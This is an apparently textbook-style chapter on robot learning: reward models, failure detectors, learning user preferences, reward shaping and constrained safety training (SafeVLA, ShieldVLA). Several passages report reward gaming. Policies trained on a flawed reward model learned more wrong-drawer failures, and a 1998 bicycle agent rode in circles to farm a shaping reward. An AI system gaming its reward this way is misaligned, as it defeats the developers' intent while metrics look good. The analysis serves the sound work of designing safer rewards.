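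Robometer had looked accurate before training. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most of those failures were attempts that achieved very little, which Robometer rightly scored low. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54%, close to chance. Training makes an outcome more frequent if it scores above the attempts it can replace, so fumbled attempts were replaced by both successes and wrong-drawer failures. The trained policies showed the same pattern on a real robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials and successes rose from 10.8% to 17.5%. A developer watching only the success rate would have seen only the improvement.

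One way to reduce false passes is to raise the pass mark. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) sets it at 0.85 for Robometer on the grounds that false passes mislead training, though enough real successes must still pass for the policy to learn from them. In a related set of drawer trials, a pass mark of 0.6 let through 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes, so raising it could easily have removed more of the successes. Luo and colleagues suggest a better check, in which the developer sorts the policy's failures by type before training and looks for any type that scores higher than the attempts it would replace. This check predicted the result in all nine of their studies. It takes little effort and guards against one form of a wider problem with rewards.

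### How far to trust an alarm

Suppose the packing robot makes 1,000 attempts, of which 960 succeed. The detector correctly identifies 95% of the successes and 80% of the failures.

| | Detector passes | Detector raises an alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly successful | 912 | 48 | 960 |
| Truly failed | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Only 32 of the 80 alarms are real, although the detector sounds good on paper. If $s$ is the robot's true success rate, $a$ the share of successes passed and $c$ the share of failures caught, the share of alarms that are real is

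$$\frac{(1-s)\,c}{(1-s)\,c+s\,(1-a)}=\frac{0.04\times0.80}{0.04\times0.80+0.96\times0.05}=0.40.$$

Failures are so rare that even a detector that seldom mistakes a success for a failure raises more false alarms than real ones. If the robot succeeded only 60% of the time, the same detector would raise 350 alarms, and 320 of them would be for actual failures. As the robot improves, a growing share of the alarms will be false, and the worker may stop taking them seriously.

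Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this detector's usefulness. The detector is right 944 times in 1,000, but a program that marked every attempt as a success would be right 960 times without detecting any failures.

The detector also gets the robot's success rate wrong, reporting 92% where the truth is 96%. A developer who knows $a$ and $c$ can correct this:

$$s=\frac{0.92-(1-c)}{a-(1-c)}=\frac{0.92-0.20}{0.95-0.20}=0.96.$$

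The correction works only if $a$ and $c$ come from the same kind of attempts at the same bench. Values from another laboratory could make the estimate worse.

### A threshold for each shop

A detector that outputs a probability leaves the user to choose the threshold below which it raises an alarm. Suppose that an alarm makes the worker check the parcel, that this costs $k$, and that she always finds the fault if there is one. A bad parcel that gets through costs the shop $m$. Passing a parcel with probability of success $p$ then has an expected cost of $(1-p)m$, so the shop should pass it without a check when

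$$p>1-\frac{k}{m}.$$

Suppose a check costs $1. A bad parcel costs shop A $5, mostly to replace a cheap T-shirt, and costs shop B $40, which covers a linen shirt and the customer's annoyance. The threshold is then 0.80 for shop A and 0.975 for shop B. The table shows invented results for 1,000 attempts and, for simplicity, the detector performs equally well for both shops. The middle row is the detector from the earlier calculation.

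| Threshold | Alarms | Real alarms | Failures let through | Cost to shop A | Cost to shop B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 34 | 24 | 16 | $114 | $674 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 32 | 8 | $120 | $400 |
| 0.975 | 182 | 38 | 2 | $192 | $262 |

Shop B does best with the strictest setting, even though nearly four in five of its alarms are false. Shop A does best with the loosest setting, and fewer alarms also help it because a parcel waiting for a check may miss the van. These costs apply only to the goods, since a hard limit covers harm to people.

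The thresholds make sense only if the probabilities are close to the actual success rates. In Chen's tests, RoboJev's stated probability differed from the actual success rate by an average of about 3 percentage points on the familiar robot and 15 in unfamiliar laboratories. An error of 15 points would almost cancel the difference between the two shops' thresholds. Each shop should therefore set its threshold using attempts from this bench that people have judged. Those attempts must include a random sample of parcels that the detector passed and a worker then opened, because a worker who opens only the parcels it flags will never find the failures it misses.

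## Teaching a robot one user's preferences

A detector tuned to shop B's costs catches creased linen but doesn't make the robot fold more carefully. To do that, the developers have to adapt the robot's behaviour to the shop's preferences. The specification covers only some of these, because people often discover what they dislike when they see the robot do it. *ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, quotes one viewer who told a robot arm to "go slower, that's stressful to watch", a preference few people would think to write down beforehand.

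Nothing a user teaches the robot in these ways should loosen a hard limit.

### What the user has to provide

The methods differ mainly in what they ask of the user.

| The user provides | What it costs the user | What it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice between two recorded attempts | Little effort per choice, but many choices | Trade-offs that are hard to put into words, such as how many seconds a crease is worth | The reason for the choice, and anything neither attempt shows |
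| A push on the arm, or a point or line drawn on the camera image | Watching the robot and reacting in time | Which object to take and by what path | How the robot should do the rest of the job |
| A remark in ordinary words | One sentence, and often a wait for retraining | New goals and ways of moving | Exact positions and paths |
| A setting, such as a speed | Very little, once the developers have built it | More or less of something the developers prepared for | Anything without a setting |

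At the packing bench, the choice of feedback method depends partly on who is present. Shop B's manager is seldom there, but could compare videos or comment on them from an office. The worker beside the robot can easily nudge the arm, but her nudges would teach it her own habits, and she may care more about a clear tray than about linen.

### Learning from comparisons

Most people can say which of two folded shirts they prefer more easily than they can give either one a mark out of 100. To turn such choices into a reward, researchers commonly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each attempt has a hidden value to the user, $r$, and that the user picks attempt $x$ over attempt $y$ with probability

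$$P(x\text{ preferred to }y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r_y-r_x}}.$$

If the two values are equal, the probability is 50%. As the gap grows, the user becomes more likely to pick the better attempt, but the formula always leaves some chance that they pick the worse one.

The developer doesn't know $r$ and has to work backwards from the choices. This means finding the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, by maximising

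$$\sum_{i}\log P(\text{chosen attempt}_i\text{ preferred to rejected attempt}_i).$$

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024), a paper on language models, describes learning a reward function from preferences as training a classifier to predict which of two answers a person will choose. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) applies the same formula to robot movements. The reward function is usually a neural network, but a simple sum is enough to show how the method works.

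In this invented case, the managers of both shops watch two attempts at the last part of a fold. The quick attempt takes 12 seconds and leaves two creases, and the careful one takes 20 seconds and leaves none. Each manager's reward is the number of seconds times one weight, plus the number of creases times another.

| | Reward for the quick fold | Reward for the careful fold | Chance of choosing the quick fold |
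|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A: −0.1 per second, −0.2 per crease | −1.6 | −2.0 | 60% |
| Shop B: −0.05 per second, −1 per crease | −2.6 | −1.0 | 17% |

The weights are easier to understand as an exchange rate between creases and time. Shop A's manager would accept a crease to save two seconds, while shop B's would accept one only to save 20 seconds.

Suppose the developer pools an equal number of choices from each manager and fits a single model. The quick fold wins about 38% of the time, halfway between the two managers' rates, so the model gives the careful fold the higher reward. A policy trained on that reward would fold slowly for shop A, whose manager usually picks the quick fold. The model also understates the shop B manager's preference for the careful fold, predicting it 62% of the time when the true figure is 83%. Collecting more choices would only make the 38% estimate more precise.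 The developer has to fit a separate reward for each shop, or at least add the manager's identity to the model's input.

Even with one user, a single pair of attempts reveals very little about the weights. Shop A's 60% determines only the gap between the two rewards, which is 0.4. Weights of −0.3 per second and −1 per crease would produce the same gap. If the quick fold left three creases, the chance that the manager prefers it would be 55% under the original weights and 35% under the alternative ones. Telling the two sets of weights apart requires showing the manager pairs that trade speed against creases at different rates.

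The reason for a choice can also be unclear. If every careful fold in the videos has the collar up, the model can't distinguish a preference for smooth linen from one for visible collars. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) addresses this by letting people attach a short reason to a choice, such as "because it avoids collisions". *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* has the user comment on one attempt instead of choosing between two. If the user asks for a faster movement, the method assumes they would prefer a faster version of that attempt to a version changed to fit some other remark. It can draw several comparisons like this from one sentence, which saves the user time if the assumption holds.

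With shop B's weights, saving 40 seconds makes up for two creases. If the manager thinks no amount of saved time could make up for them, the specification needs a hard limit on creases.

### Turning a spoken remark into a reward

Comparisons are a slow way to teach a robot a preference that the user could state in a few words. *ROSETTA* (ICLR 2026) turns users' remarks into reward code. The user watches a video of the robot and comments on it freely, and a vision-language model then rewrites the comment so that it makes sense on its own. In one case, after an earlier request that the ball start further back, the comment was "no, get it to the center". The rewritten version stated that the robot had failed to push the ball to the centre of the target and should do so while still starting further back.

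A second step breaks the request into stages that the robot can earn reward for one at a time. A third step writes the code and checks it against a list of common mistakes in geometry and reward design. The system produces several versions of the reward and trains policies on some of them in simulation. The user watches the results and picks a favourite, which the system uses as the starting point when it responds to the user's next remark.

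Srivastava and colleagues tested this with people hired through an online work platform, who gave 116 preferences in 35 chains of two to four remarks. The robot worked in five simulated settings with balls, cubes, bins and a drawer. The team measured three things:

- Robotics experts rated how well each of the three steps kept the meaning of the remark. The three ratings multiplied together came to 78%, which is what three ratings of about 92% would give.
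- The trained policies met the success condition in the code 87% of the time on average.
- The person who had made the remark was more satisfied with the new behaviour than with the old in 86% of cases.

The success rate is normally the main result in robotics, but here it cannot measure agreement with the user, because the system writes its own success condition. If the system misinterprets the user's remark, the robot can succeed at the wrong task. Srivastava and colleagues saw this when they removed the rewriting step. When a remark was unclear, the later steps often returned the old reward almost unchanged. The robot already did well on that reward, so success rates stayed high while satisfaction fell.

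One person asked the robot to push a ball along the table to a place beside a bin. The policies with high success rates picked the ball up and put it down there. The person preferred a policy that gave the ball a gentle, ineffective push and had a success rate of zero, because they cared more about the pushing than about where the ball ended up. Overall, only 66% of the policies people chose had the highest success rate among their options, so a developer who always selected the most successful policy would have overruled the user about a third of the time.

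The satisfaction figure is better evidence, but it slightly overstates how well the method works. People chose from several videos, which gave the system more than one chance to satisfy them. Srivastava and colleagues also asked them not to refer to earlier moments in the attempt or request several goals at once, which excluded requests a shop would make, such as "Faster, but without creases."

*ROSETTA* compares its method with Eureka and Text2Reward, two earlier systems that use language models to write reward code. According to the project page, ROSETTA did better when the person changed what the task required, as about 80% of the remarks did. The older systems did as well or better when the person only wanted a correction. The test suited ROSETTA because it allowed only one round, and the older systems were designed to refine a fixed goal over several. One round is still a reasonable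 test for users who don't want to repeat their feedback.

Mistakes can also carry over from one remark to the next. In one chain of remarks, the reward code set the robot's target 10 centimetres above an apple it had to pick up. The robot happened to learn the task anyway, but the system copied the error into its next reward. This time the gripper never went low enough to take the apple, and success and satisfaction were both zero.

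Reward code can only refer to things the program can measure. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that a generated reward may be precise and still miss the intended behaviour if the available variables leave out something important. ROSETTA's simulator supplied the exact position of every cube. On a real robot arm, the team tracked the cubes with a camera, which is much easier than measuring a crease in white linen. Policies trained in simulation succeeded on the real arm 72.5% of the time after the first remark and 80% after the second, but the test covered only four chains.

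A language model can also add preferences that nobody expressed. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), researchers asked one to write a reward for a walking robot. It sensibly rewarded forward speed, upright posture and height, but it also penalised walking faster than 1 metre a second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, though the task counted neither as a mistake. The researchers kept whichever of five answers ran best as code and chose not to refine it using training results, so this is a poor guide to what a careful developer would get, but it is a good reason to have someone read the code before training starts.

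In *From Words to Rewards*, Urcelay et al. (2026) use a language model to turn written feedback into labels for individual moments of a robot's attempt at a task, then train a separate reward model on those labels. They report that this method needed fewer interactions with people than the methods they compared it with.

### Steering the robot while it works

All these methods change the reward and then retrain the policy, which doesn't help a worker who sees the gripper heading for the wrong parcel. MIT EECS's *Robotic helper making mistakes?* describes a method from MIT and NVIDIA that keeps the policy unchanged but changes which movement it selects. The user can point to an object on the camera image, trace a path on the screen, or push the arm by hand. A push gives the most information because a line on a flat image leaves out depth.

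The policy has learned many physically feasible movements, and the method picks the one closest to what the user indicated. This should prevent a correction from causing a new accident, such as knocking books off the shelf while reaching for the right box. In simulation and with a real arm in a toy kitchen, the success rate was 21% higher than with an alternative that ignored the user. This shows that the user's input helped, but not that steering works better than taking over the arm completely.

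Many current policies produce a short stretch of movement, called an action chunk, by starting with random numbers and refining them step by step. *VG-Steer* (2026) explains how a user's wishes can enter this process. At each step, the program adds a small push towards what the user wants. For one common family of policies, the rule can be written as

$$a_{k+1}=a_k+h\left[v(a_k)-\lambda\,\nabla D(a_k,u)\right],$$

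where $a_k$ is the unfinished movement, $h$ is the step size, and $v$ is the policy's own refinement. $D$ measures how far the movement is from the user's indication $u$, and its gradient $\nabla D$ shows which change would increase that distance fastest. If $\lambda$ is zero, the robot ignores the user. If it is very large, the robot follows the user into movements that the policy would never produce.

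Choosing among learned movements is safe in one respect, but the right correction may not be among them. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPrompt*, argue that recovering from a failure can require a movement the policy never learned. Their system trains a small separate model to turn a sketch, a point or a rough direction into a complete draft movement, $a_{\text{draft}}$. It then mixes the draft with random noise $\epsilon$,

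$$z=(1-\gamma)\,a_{\text{draft}}+\gamma\,\epsilon,$$

and the original policy refines the result. With $\gamma=0$ the robot carries out the draft exactly, and with $\gamma=1$ the policy acts alone. The system raises $\gamma$ from one action chunk to the next, so the user has most control straight after drawing and the policy gradually takes over again.

Zou and colleagues tried this on three policies, with 100 demonstrations for each task. The robot moved in the direction the user indicated after at least 97% of interventions, but this did not guarantee that it finished the task. One policy, FastWAM, followed every intervention, yet its average progress through the task rose only from 46% to between 52% and 62%, depending on the target. With the same system, the average progress of a stronger policy, π0.5, rose from 60% to between 72% and 90%. Users had to step in two to five times per attempt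 on average, which is acceptable while a robot is learning but would tire a worker with hundreds of parcels to pack. The team also trained the robot on the steered attempts, and it then needed less help.

Speed is another weakness. The MIT researchers want to speed up their selection procedure, and Jiang, Wang and colleagues write in *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy* that existing steering methods generally respond too slowly to adapt to preferences or avoid obstacles as they arise. A worker should therefore not rely on steering to keep the arm away from people.

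The robot also may not learn from steering why the user intervened. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) argues that real steering requires understanding the preference behind the correction. If the worker pulls the gripper away from a parcel with a jar in it, a method that matches only her movement gives the robot no basis for avoiding the next jar.

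### Settings the robot has practised with

Developers can prepare for some preferences by training the policy with adjustable settings. In *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots* (2024), Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues built a painting robot at Tufts University. The robot traced a heart or a house by itself while the user changed the style of the line with two sliders, one for the height of the brush and one for its angle.

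During training, the program moved the sliders at random, and the robot had to adjust its movements while still following the shape. A second network predicted the slider settings from the robot's behaviour, and the robot earned more reward the closer the prediction was, which made each setting visible in the way it moved. The robot lost reward whenever it stopped making progress along the outline, so it could not match the slider settings just by waving the brush about.

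In a study of 23 people, 82% agreed that the sliders gave them control, compared with 30% for a version where they picked one of six fixed styles beforehand. Most preferred the sliders despite finding them much more mentally demanding. The fixed styles produced the most consistent tracing, and several people said they would be ideal for mass production. Fixed styles would probably suit the packing bench too, since shop A wants thousands of T-shirts folded the same way and nobody wants to stay beside the robot to adjust it.

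Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) announces a general-purpose policy that takes similar settings in its prompt. Along with an instruction in words, the prompt can specify how fast and how well the robot should work. It can also include a subgoal image, which shows how the scene should look at the end of the current step. A separate model generates these images while the robot works. For example, a picture of a shirt lying flat with its collar up specifies a layout that would take several sentences to describe.

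The settings also let the policy learn from slow or clumsy attempts, which would normally teach it bad habits. If these attempts are labelled as slow or clumsy, the policy can train on them and still perform better when the user asks for high quality. Physical Intelligence reports that this single model matched the success rates of its separately trained specialists at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, and was sometimes faster.

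Those results cover success and speed, but they don't show how closely the robot keeps to a requested speed or whether a higher quality setting would mean fewer creases. The labels reflect the developers' idea of quality, which may differ from shop B's, so the shop should ask for 50 shirts at each quality level and count the creases before relying on the setting.

Users can also coach π0.7 in words, one step at a time. The company did this with an air fryer, after collecting no demonstrations of how to use one. It then used the coaching to train a higher-level policy that gives the instructions itself, so the user doesn't have to keep repeating them.

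### When a user takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar

The main objection to user control is that it can put the policy in a situation its training didn't cover, where the robot may behave erratically. The user has mostly seen the robot succeed, so they have no warning of this.

In *Imagining In-distribution States*, Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people to water flowers using a robot that had learned to carry a cup without spilling it. The robot moved the cup along a row of five containers while the person turned the robot's wrist to pour, with small beads in place of water. Training had taught the robot to avoid pouring, and with the unaltered policy, the arm tended to move away from the person as soon as the cup tipped, instead of continuing along the row. Five people exploited this by waiting until the cup was near the far end, so that it would travel back over the containers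 as they poured. Most of them needed nearly all of the minute they had to work this out.

The proposed remedy is to give the policy a false but familiar picture of its situation. When a detector finds that the robot is in an unfamiliar state $s$, the program replaces it with the closest state in $D$, the set of states from the robot's normal work:

$$s'=\arg\min_{\tilde s\in D} d(s,\tilde s),$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. The policy then acts as though the cup were still upright and carries on along the row, which is what most people expected.

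The team scored each attempt by how far the five containers fell short of an even share of 68 grams. The remedy did much better than the unaltered policy, but only slightly better than a third version in which the robot stopped moving along the row while beads were falling. The statistical evidence for this slight difference was weak. The remedy also met people's expectations better than either alternative, and people whose expectations it met tended to pour more accurately.

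This is useful evidence that predictable behaviour helps users, but it comes from one harmless task. The remedy hides the robot's real state from its policy, which would be dangerous if that state mattered for safety. Suppose the worker at the packing bench holds the robot's left arm up to free a trapped sleeve. A policy that acts as though the arm were in its usual place might bring it down on her hand. Any check on contact or distance must therefore use the real state, even if the policy doesn't receive it.

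Training with the user's controls, as the painting study did, avoids the deception, because the policy has practised with the settings people will choose. But it covers only the controls the developers thought of. For example, nobody at Tufts had trained the cup-carrying robot to water flowers. For requests that nobody foresaw, stopping is the better choice wherever the arm could reach a person. In the watering study, stopping made users a little less accurate and somewhat slower, but many learned to work with it after a few tries.

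## Training with rewards and costs that discourage harm

A robot can fold exactly as shop B wants and still swing its arm into the aisle. Developers can make such movements rarer by deducting points from the reward whenever one occurs. Or they can count harmful events in a separate number, called a cost, and train the robot to keep it under a limit. Either way, training has to use an assessment of the whole attempt to change particular movements.

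### From a verdict to better movements

Amin and colleagues' method for this is called Recap. Its reward subtracts one point for every step and many more for failure, but a 200-second attempt contains 10,000 steps, so it is hard to tell from the overall result how good any single step was.

Recap therefore trains a second model, the value function, to predict the total reward still to come from the camera images and the instruction. In an attempt that is going well, this is minus the number of steps left until success. Comparing two predictions a second apart shows whether the robot did better than expected in between. At 50 steps a second, the calculation is

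$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t),$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $o_t$ is what the robot senses at step $t$, and $V$ is the value function's prediction. The result, $A_t$, is called the advantage. Suppose the value function predicts that 1,000 steps remain. If it predicts 900 a second later, the advantage is $-50-900+1{,}000=50$, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the gripper drops a sleeve and the prediction rises to 1,050, the advantage is $-100$.

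The program labels each movement "positive" or "negative" by comparing its advantage with a threshold. For most tasks, the team set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they set it so that only about 10% did. The policy trains on all the movements, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, the program always supplies the positive label, so the policy tends to produce movements like those labelled positive in training.

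Recap labels every human correction as positive. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but they admit that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. A worker at the packing bench who hurriedly pulled the arm across the aisle to save a shirt would teach the robot that this was a good movement.

In tests of Recap on real robots, a robot folded 50% more T-shirts and shorts per hour after two rounds of 300 attempts each, with no human corrections. Box assembly took more data, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 corrected ones in each round. Hourly output fell after the first round but was twice its starting level after the second.

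The orange T-shirt test, in which a collar-down fold counted as a failure, is more relevant to preventing harm. The researchers laid the shirt out so that the earlier policy often folded it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. A developer can therefore remove an unwanted behaviour by marking it as a failure, at least if it is common enough to learn from. A collision that happened once in 1,000 attempts would probably appear only once or twice in those two rounds, if at all.

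Pushing a policy too hard towards high-scoring movements can also be risky. Amin and colleagues can strengthen the effect of the positive label while the robot works, but they found that a strong setting can make the robot move too aggressively, so they rely mainly on the threshold.

### Extra rewards for progress

A robot that earns a reward only at the end of an attempt can take a long time to learn, so developers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. However, the robot may learn to collect the smaller rewards without doing the job.

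In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but deducted nothing for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles near the starting point, earning the reward again each time it turned towards the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. The developer first gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. At the packing bench, this might be minus the parcel's distance from the conveyor. When the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

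$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Adding this reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The reason is that the extra rewards over a whole attempt mostly cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, the added rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$. The robot can't change where it started, so this shifts every policy's total by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. With $\gamma=1$, a bicycle that rides in a full circle gains nothing overall, because it loses as much riding away from the goal as it gains riding toward it.

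Ng and colleagues also proved the converse. Unless the developer knows more about the task, adding any reward that doesn't have this form may make a worse policy score highest. This result is still useful for checking rewards in current work. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains a simulated wheeled robot to reach a coloured ball. It rewards the robot for getting closer, which has the safe form if $\gamma=1$, and gives a bonus of 5 for coming within half a metre, which ends the attempt. But it also gives a small reward at every step for facing the right way and being near the ball. If the robot waited just outside the half-metre line, facing the ball, it would receive about 0.087 a step. After 58 steps, or about six seconds, the total would exceed the bonus, which the robot could still get by rolling forward. This calculation ignores discounting, which could remove the incentive to wait,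 and it doesn't show that the trained robot behaved this way.

Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, but it can't forbid anything. If the developer lowers the potential of every state with the arm over the aisle by 10 points, the robot loses 10 points when the arm swings out and regains them when it returns, so the swing has no net effect on its reward. A penalty for harm has to change which policy is best, so the robot must not be able to earn it back.

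The theorem applies to the best possible policy. Training usually stops short of that policy, so even safe shaping can affect what the robot ends up doing.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the packing robot can carry a parcel to the conveyor by two routes. The fast route passes over the edge of the bench and succeeds 98% of the time, but in 5% of attempts the arm touches something in the aisle, usually a parked trolley and occasionally a person. The slow route stays behind the edge, where the arm has less room to turn, so it succeeds 93% of the time, but the arm touches something in only 0.1% of attempts. These figures are invented.

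The robot earns 1 point for a success and loses $p$ points for a contact. Its average reward is $0.98-0.05p$ by the fast route and $0.93-0.001p$ by the slow one. The slow route is therefore better only if

$$p>\frac{0.98-0.93}{0.05-0.001}\approx1.02.$$

| Penalty per contact | Fast route | Slow route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.955 | 0.930 | Fast |
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.929 | Fast |
| 2 | 0.880 | 0.928 | Slow |
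| 1,000 | −49.02 | −0.07 | Stay still |

With a penalty of 1, the fast route is still best, and the robot would touch something in one attempt in 20, even though each contact cancels the reward for a whole parcel. Doubling the penalty cuts the contact rate by a factor of 50. The rate doesn't fall gradually as the penalty rises, so a developer who tried 0.5 and then 1 might wrongly conclude that penalties don't work.

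Marking every attempt with a contact as a failure, as Recap did with the collar, isn't enough here either. If contacts are equally likely in successful and failed attempts, the fast route succeeds without contact 93.1% of the time and the slow route 92.9%. The fast route still scores higher, and a reward like Recap's would favour it further because it takes fewer steps.

A penalty can also be too large. Above 930 points, even the slow route's rare contacts lose the robot more points than it earns, so it scores highest by not moving. A developer who thinks no number of parcels is worth an injury may well choose a penalty that large.

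The right penalty also changes as the robot improves. If practice reduced the fast route's contact rate to 2%, the robot would choose that route at any penalty below about 2.63. A penalty of 2, which had kept the arm behind the edge, would then let it swing over the aisle again.

### A limit on the average

Constrained training spares the developer from guessing the penalty. The developer chooses a limit $d$ on the average cost and looks for the policy that solves

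$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\le d,$$

where $R$ is the total reward of an attempt and $C$ its total cost. At the packing bench, $C$ could be 1 for an attempt with a contact and 0 for one without. The usual method is to turn the problem into

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]-d\right).$$

The number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, is a penalty that training adjusts. It rises while the robot is over the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the robot is under it.

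Suppose the limit is a contact in 1% of attempts. With $\lambda$ at zero, the robot takes the fast route and is four percentage points over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. Once it passes 1.02, the robot switches to the slow route. It is now 0.9 points under the limit, so $\lambda$ slowly falls until the fast route is best again. Because $\lambda$ rises more than four times as fast as it falls, the robot spends about 18% of its time on the fast route. This is the largest share the limit allows, since

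$$0.05q+0.001(1-q)=0.01\quad\text{gives}\quad q\approx0.18.$$

In 1,000 attempts, this mixture produces ten contacts, the maximum allowed, and about nine of them happen on the 184 fast attempts. The success rate is 93.9%, slightly better than the slow route alone. Meeting the limit on average doesn't protect someone who walks past during a fast attempt, because the chance of contact on that attempt is still 5%.

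A developer could require the policy to use a single route, in which case only the slow one would meet the limit. But real policies don't choose from a list of routes, and they can meet an average limit by being careful in most situations and careless in a few. The switching is also a practical problem, because if training stopped while $\lambda$ was below 1.02, the developer would get a policy that always took the fast route.

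The result also depends on what the developer counts as a cost. If one cost covers every contact, brushing a trolley counts the same as hitting a person, and all the contacts the limit allows could be with people. Separate costs with separate limits would fix this. But if every movement carries some risk, the robot cannot meet a limit of zero contacts with people, so $\lambda$ would keep rising until the robot stopped moving.

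Learning to keep a cost low also requires enough examples of the harmful event, which on a real robot means real collisions. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids them by training the policy inside a world model, a program that predicts the video the cameras would record after a given movement. The program also predicts the safety cost, so the robot can learn from predicted collisions. But it will learn the wrong lesson if those predictions are unrealistic.

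### SafeVLA's simulated homes

The best-known test of constrained training on vision-language-action models is by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*. They trained a simulated mobile robot to find objects, pick them up, or do both, using 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes. They looked for five kinds of danger:

- narrow corners, where the robot gets stuck or keeps colliding
- obstacles it has seen but can no longer see
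- fragile objects close to the one it has to pick up
- precariously placed objects, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- dangerous equipment, such as a stove that is switched on

Each violation adds 1 to the cost. If a violation unfolds over several steps, as when the robot knocks a vase into a second object that then falls, it counts once, at the last of those steps. The baseline is FLaRe, an earlier reinforcement learning method that mainly aimed to improve task success.

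| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the total cost across the three tasks fell by 83.58%. The success rate rose by about three percentage points on average, so in these tests the robot didn't become safer by doing less. A variant of FLaRe that apparently put safety into the reward did worse. In the hardest task, it reduced the cost to 18.2, but its success rate fell to 45%. This favours a constraint over a penalty, although a different penalty might have done better.

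SafeVLA's robot still averaged about eight violations per attempt in the hardest task, down from 43 but too many for a robot in a real home. *VLSA* (2025) also criticises this kind of training for treating safety as a soft objective, with nothing to enforce a boundary while the robot is running. The packing example supports this criticism, because a policy can meet the limit and still take the fast route when someone is in the aisle.

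### Training differently near danger

ShieldVLA, Tayal and Nambi's method, replaces the average with an estimate of whether the robot can still avoid harm from its current situation. This idea comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory. A model called the safety critic makes the estimate. When the critic classifies the situation as safe, the policy learns only from the task reward; otherwise, it learns only how to get back to safety.

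At the packing bench, the robot would learn to work fast while its arm was well behind the edge. If the arm was moving outwards too fast to stop in time, the robot would learn to brake or turn away, regardless of the reward for the parcel. That reward could then never outweigh a contact, provided the critic recognised the danger.

The critic learns from scores that a vision-language model gives to the camera images, so nobody has to label individual moments by hand. For the wheeled robot, the model answers five questions, including how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. The program adds up the answers, giving more weight to closeness and contact, and adjusts the total using a record of whether anything unsafe happened in each attempt.

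However, the scores are a weak point. On images from before a contact, when a warning matters most, the best version ranked an unsafe image as more dangerous than a safe one only about 61% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA on five benchmarks, all in simulation, with 200 trials each. The cost is the average per trial.

| Benchmark | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA |
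|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple car | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot, coloured balls | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| SafeVLA's homes, navigation | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| SafeVLA's homes, fetching | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Robot arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

They report that ShieldVLA lowered the cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. The success figure matches the table, but the five reductions in cost average only 47%. Adding up the costs before calculating the reduction, as Zhang and colleagues did, gives 55%. ShieldVLA is still clearly ahead on every benchmark, though the comparison included only one published method for safe training, SafeVLA.

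SafeVLA's success rates here are much lower than in its own paper (34% instead of 63.7% for fetching), although its costs are similar. The main reason is probably that Tayal and Nambi count a trial as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without a single violation. This measure is more useful to a buyer, and even ShieldVLA failed about half of the fetching trials by it.

In a further experiment with the wheeled robot, Tayal and Nambi kept the same safety critic but used it to set an ordinary penalty, as a Lagrange multiplier would. The cost was 7.8, far below SafeVLA's 14.6, while success stayed at 33%. Training separately for safe and dangerous situations lowered the cost only a little further, to 6.9, but raised success to 54%. On this benchmark, most of the added safety came from the critic, and the separate training mainly improved the robot's success rate.

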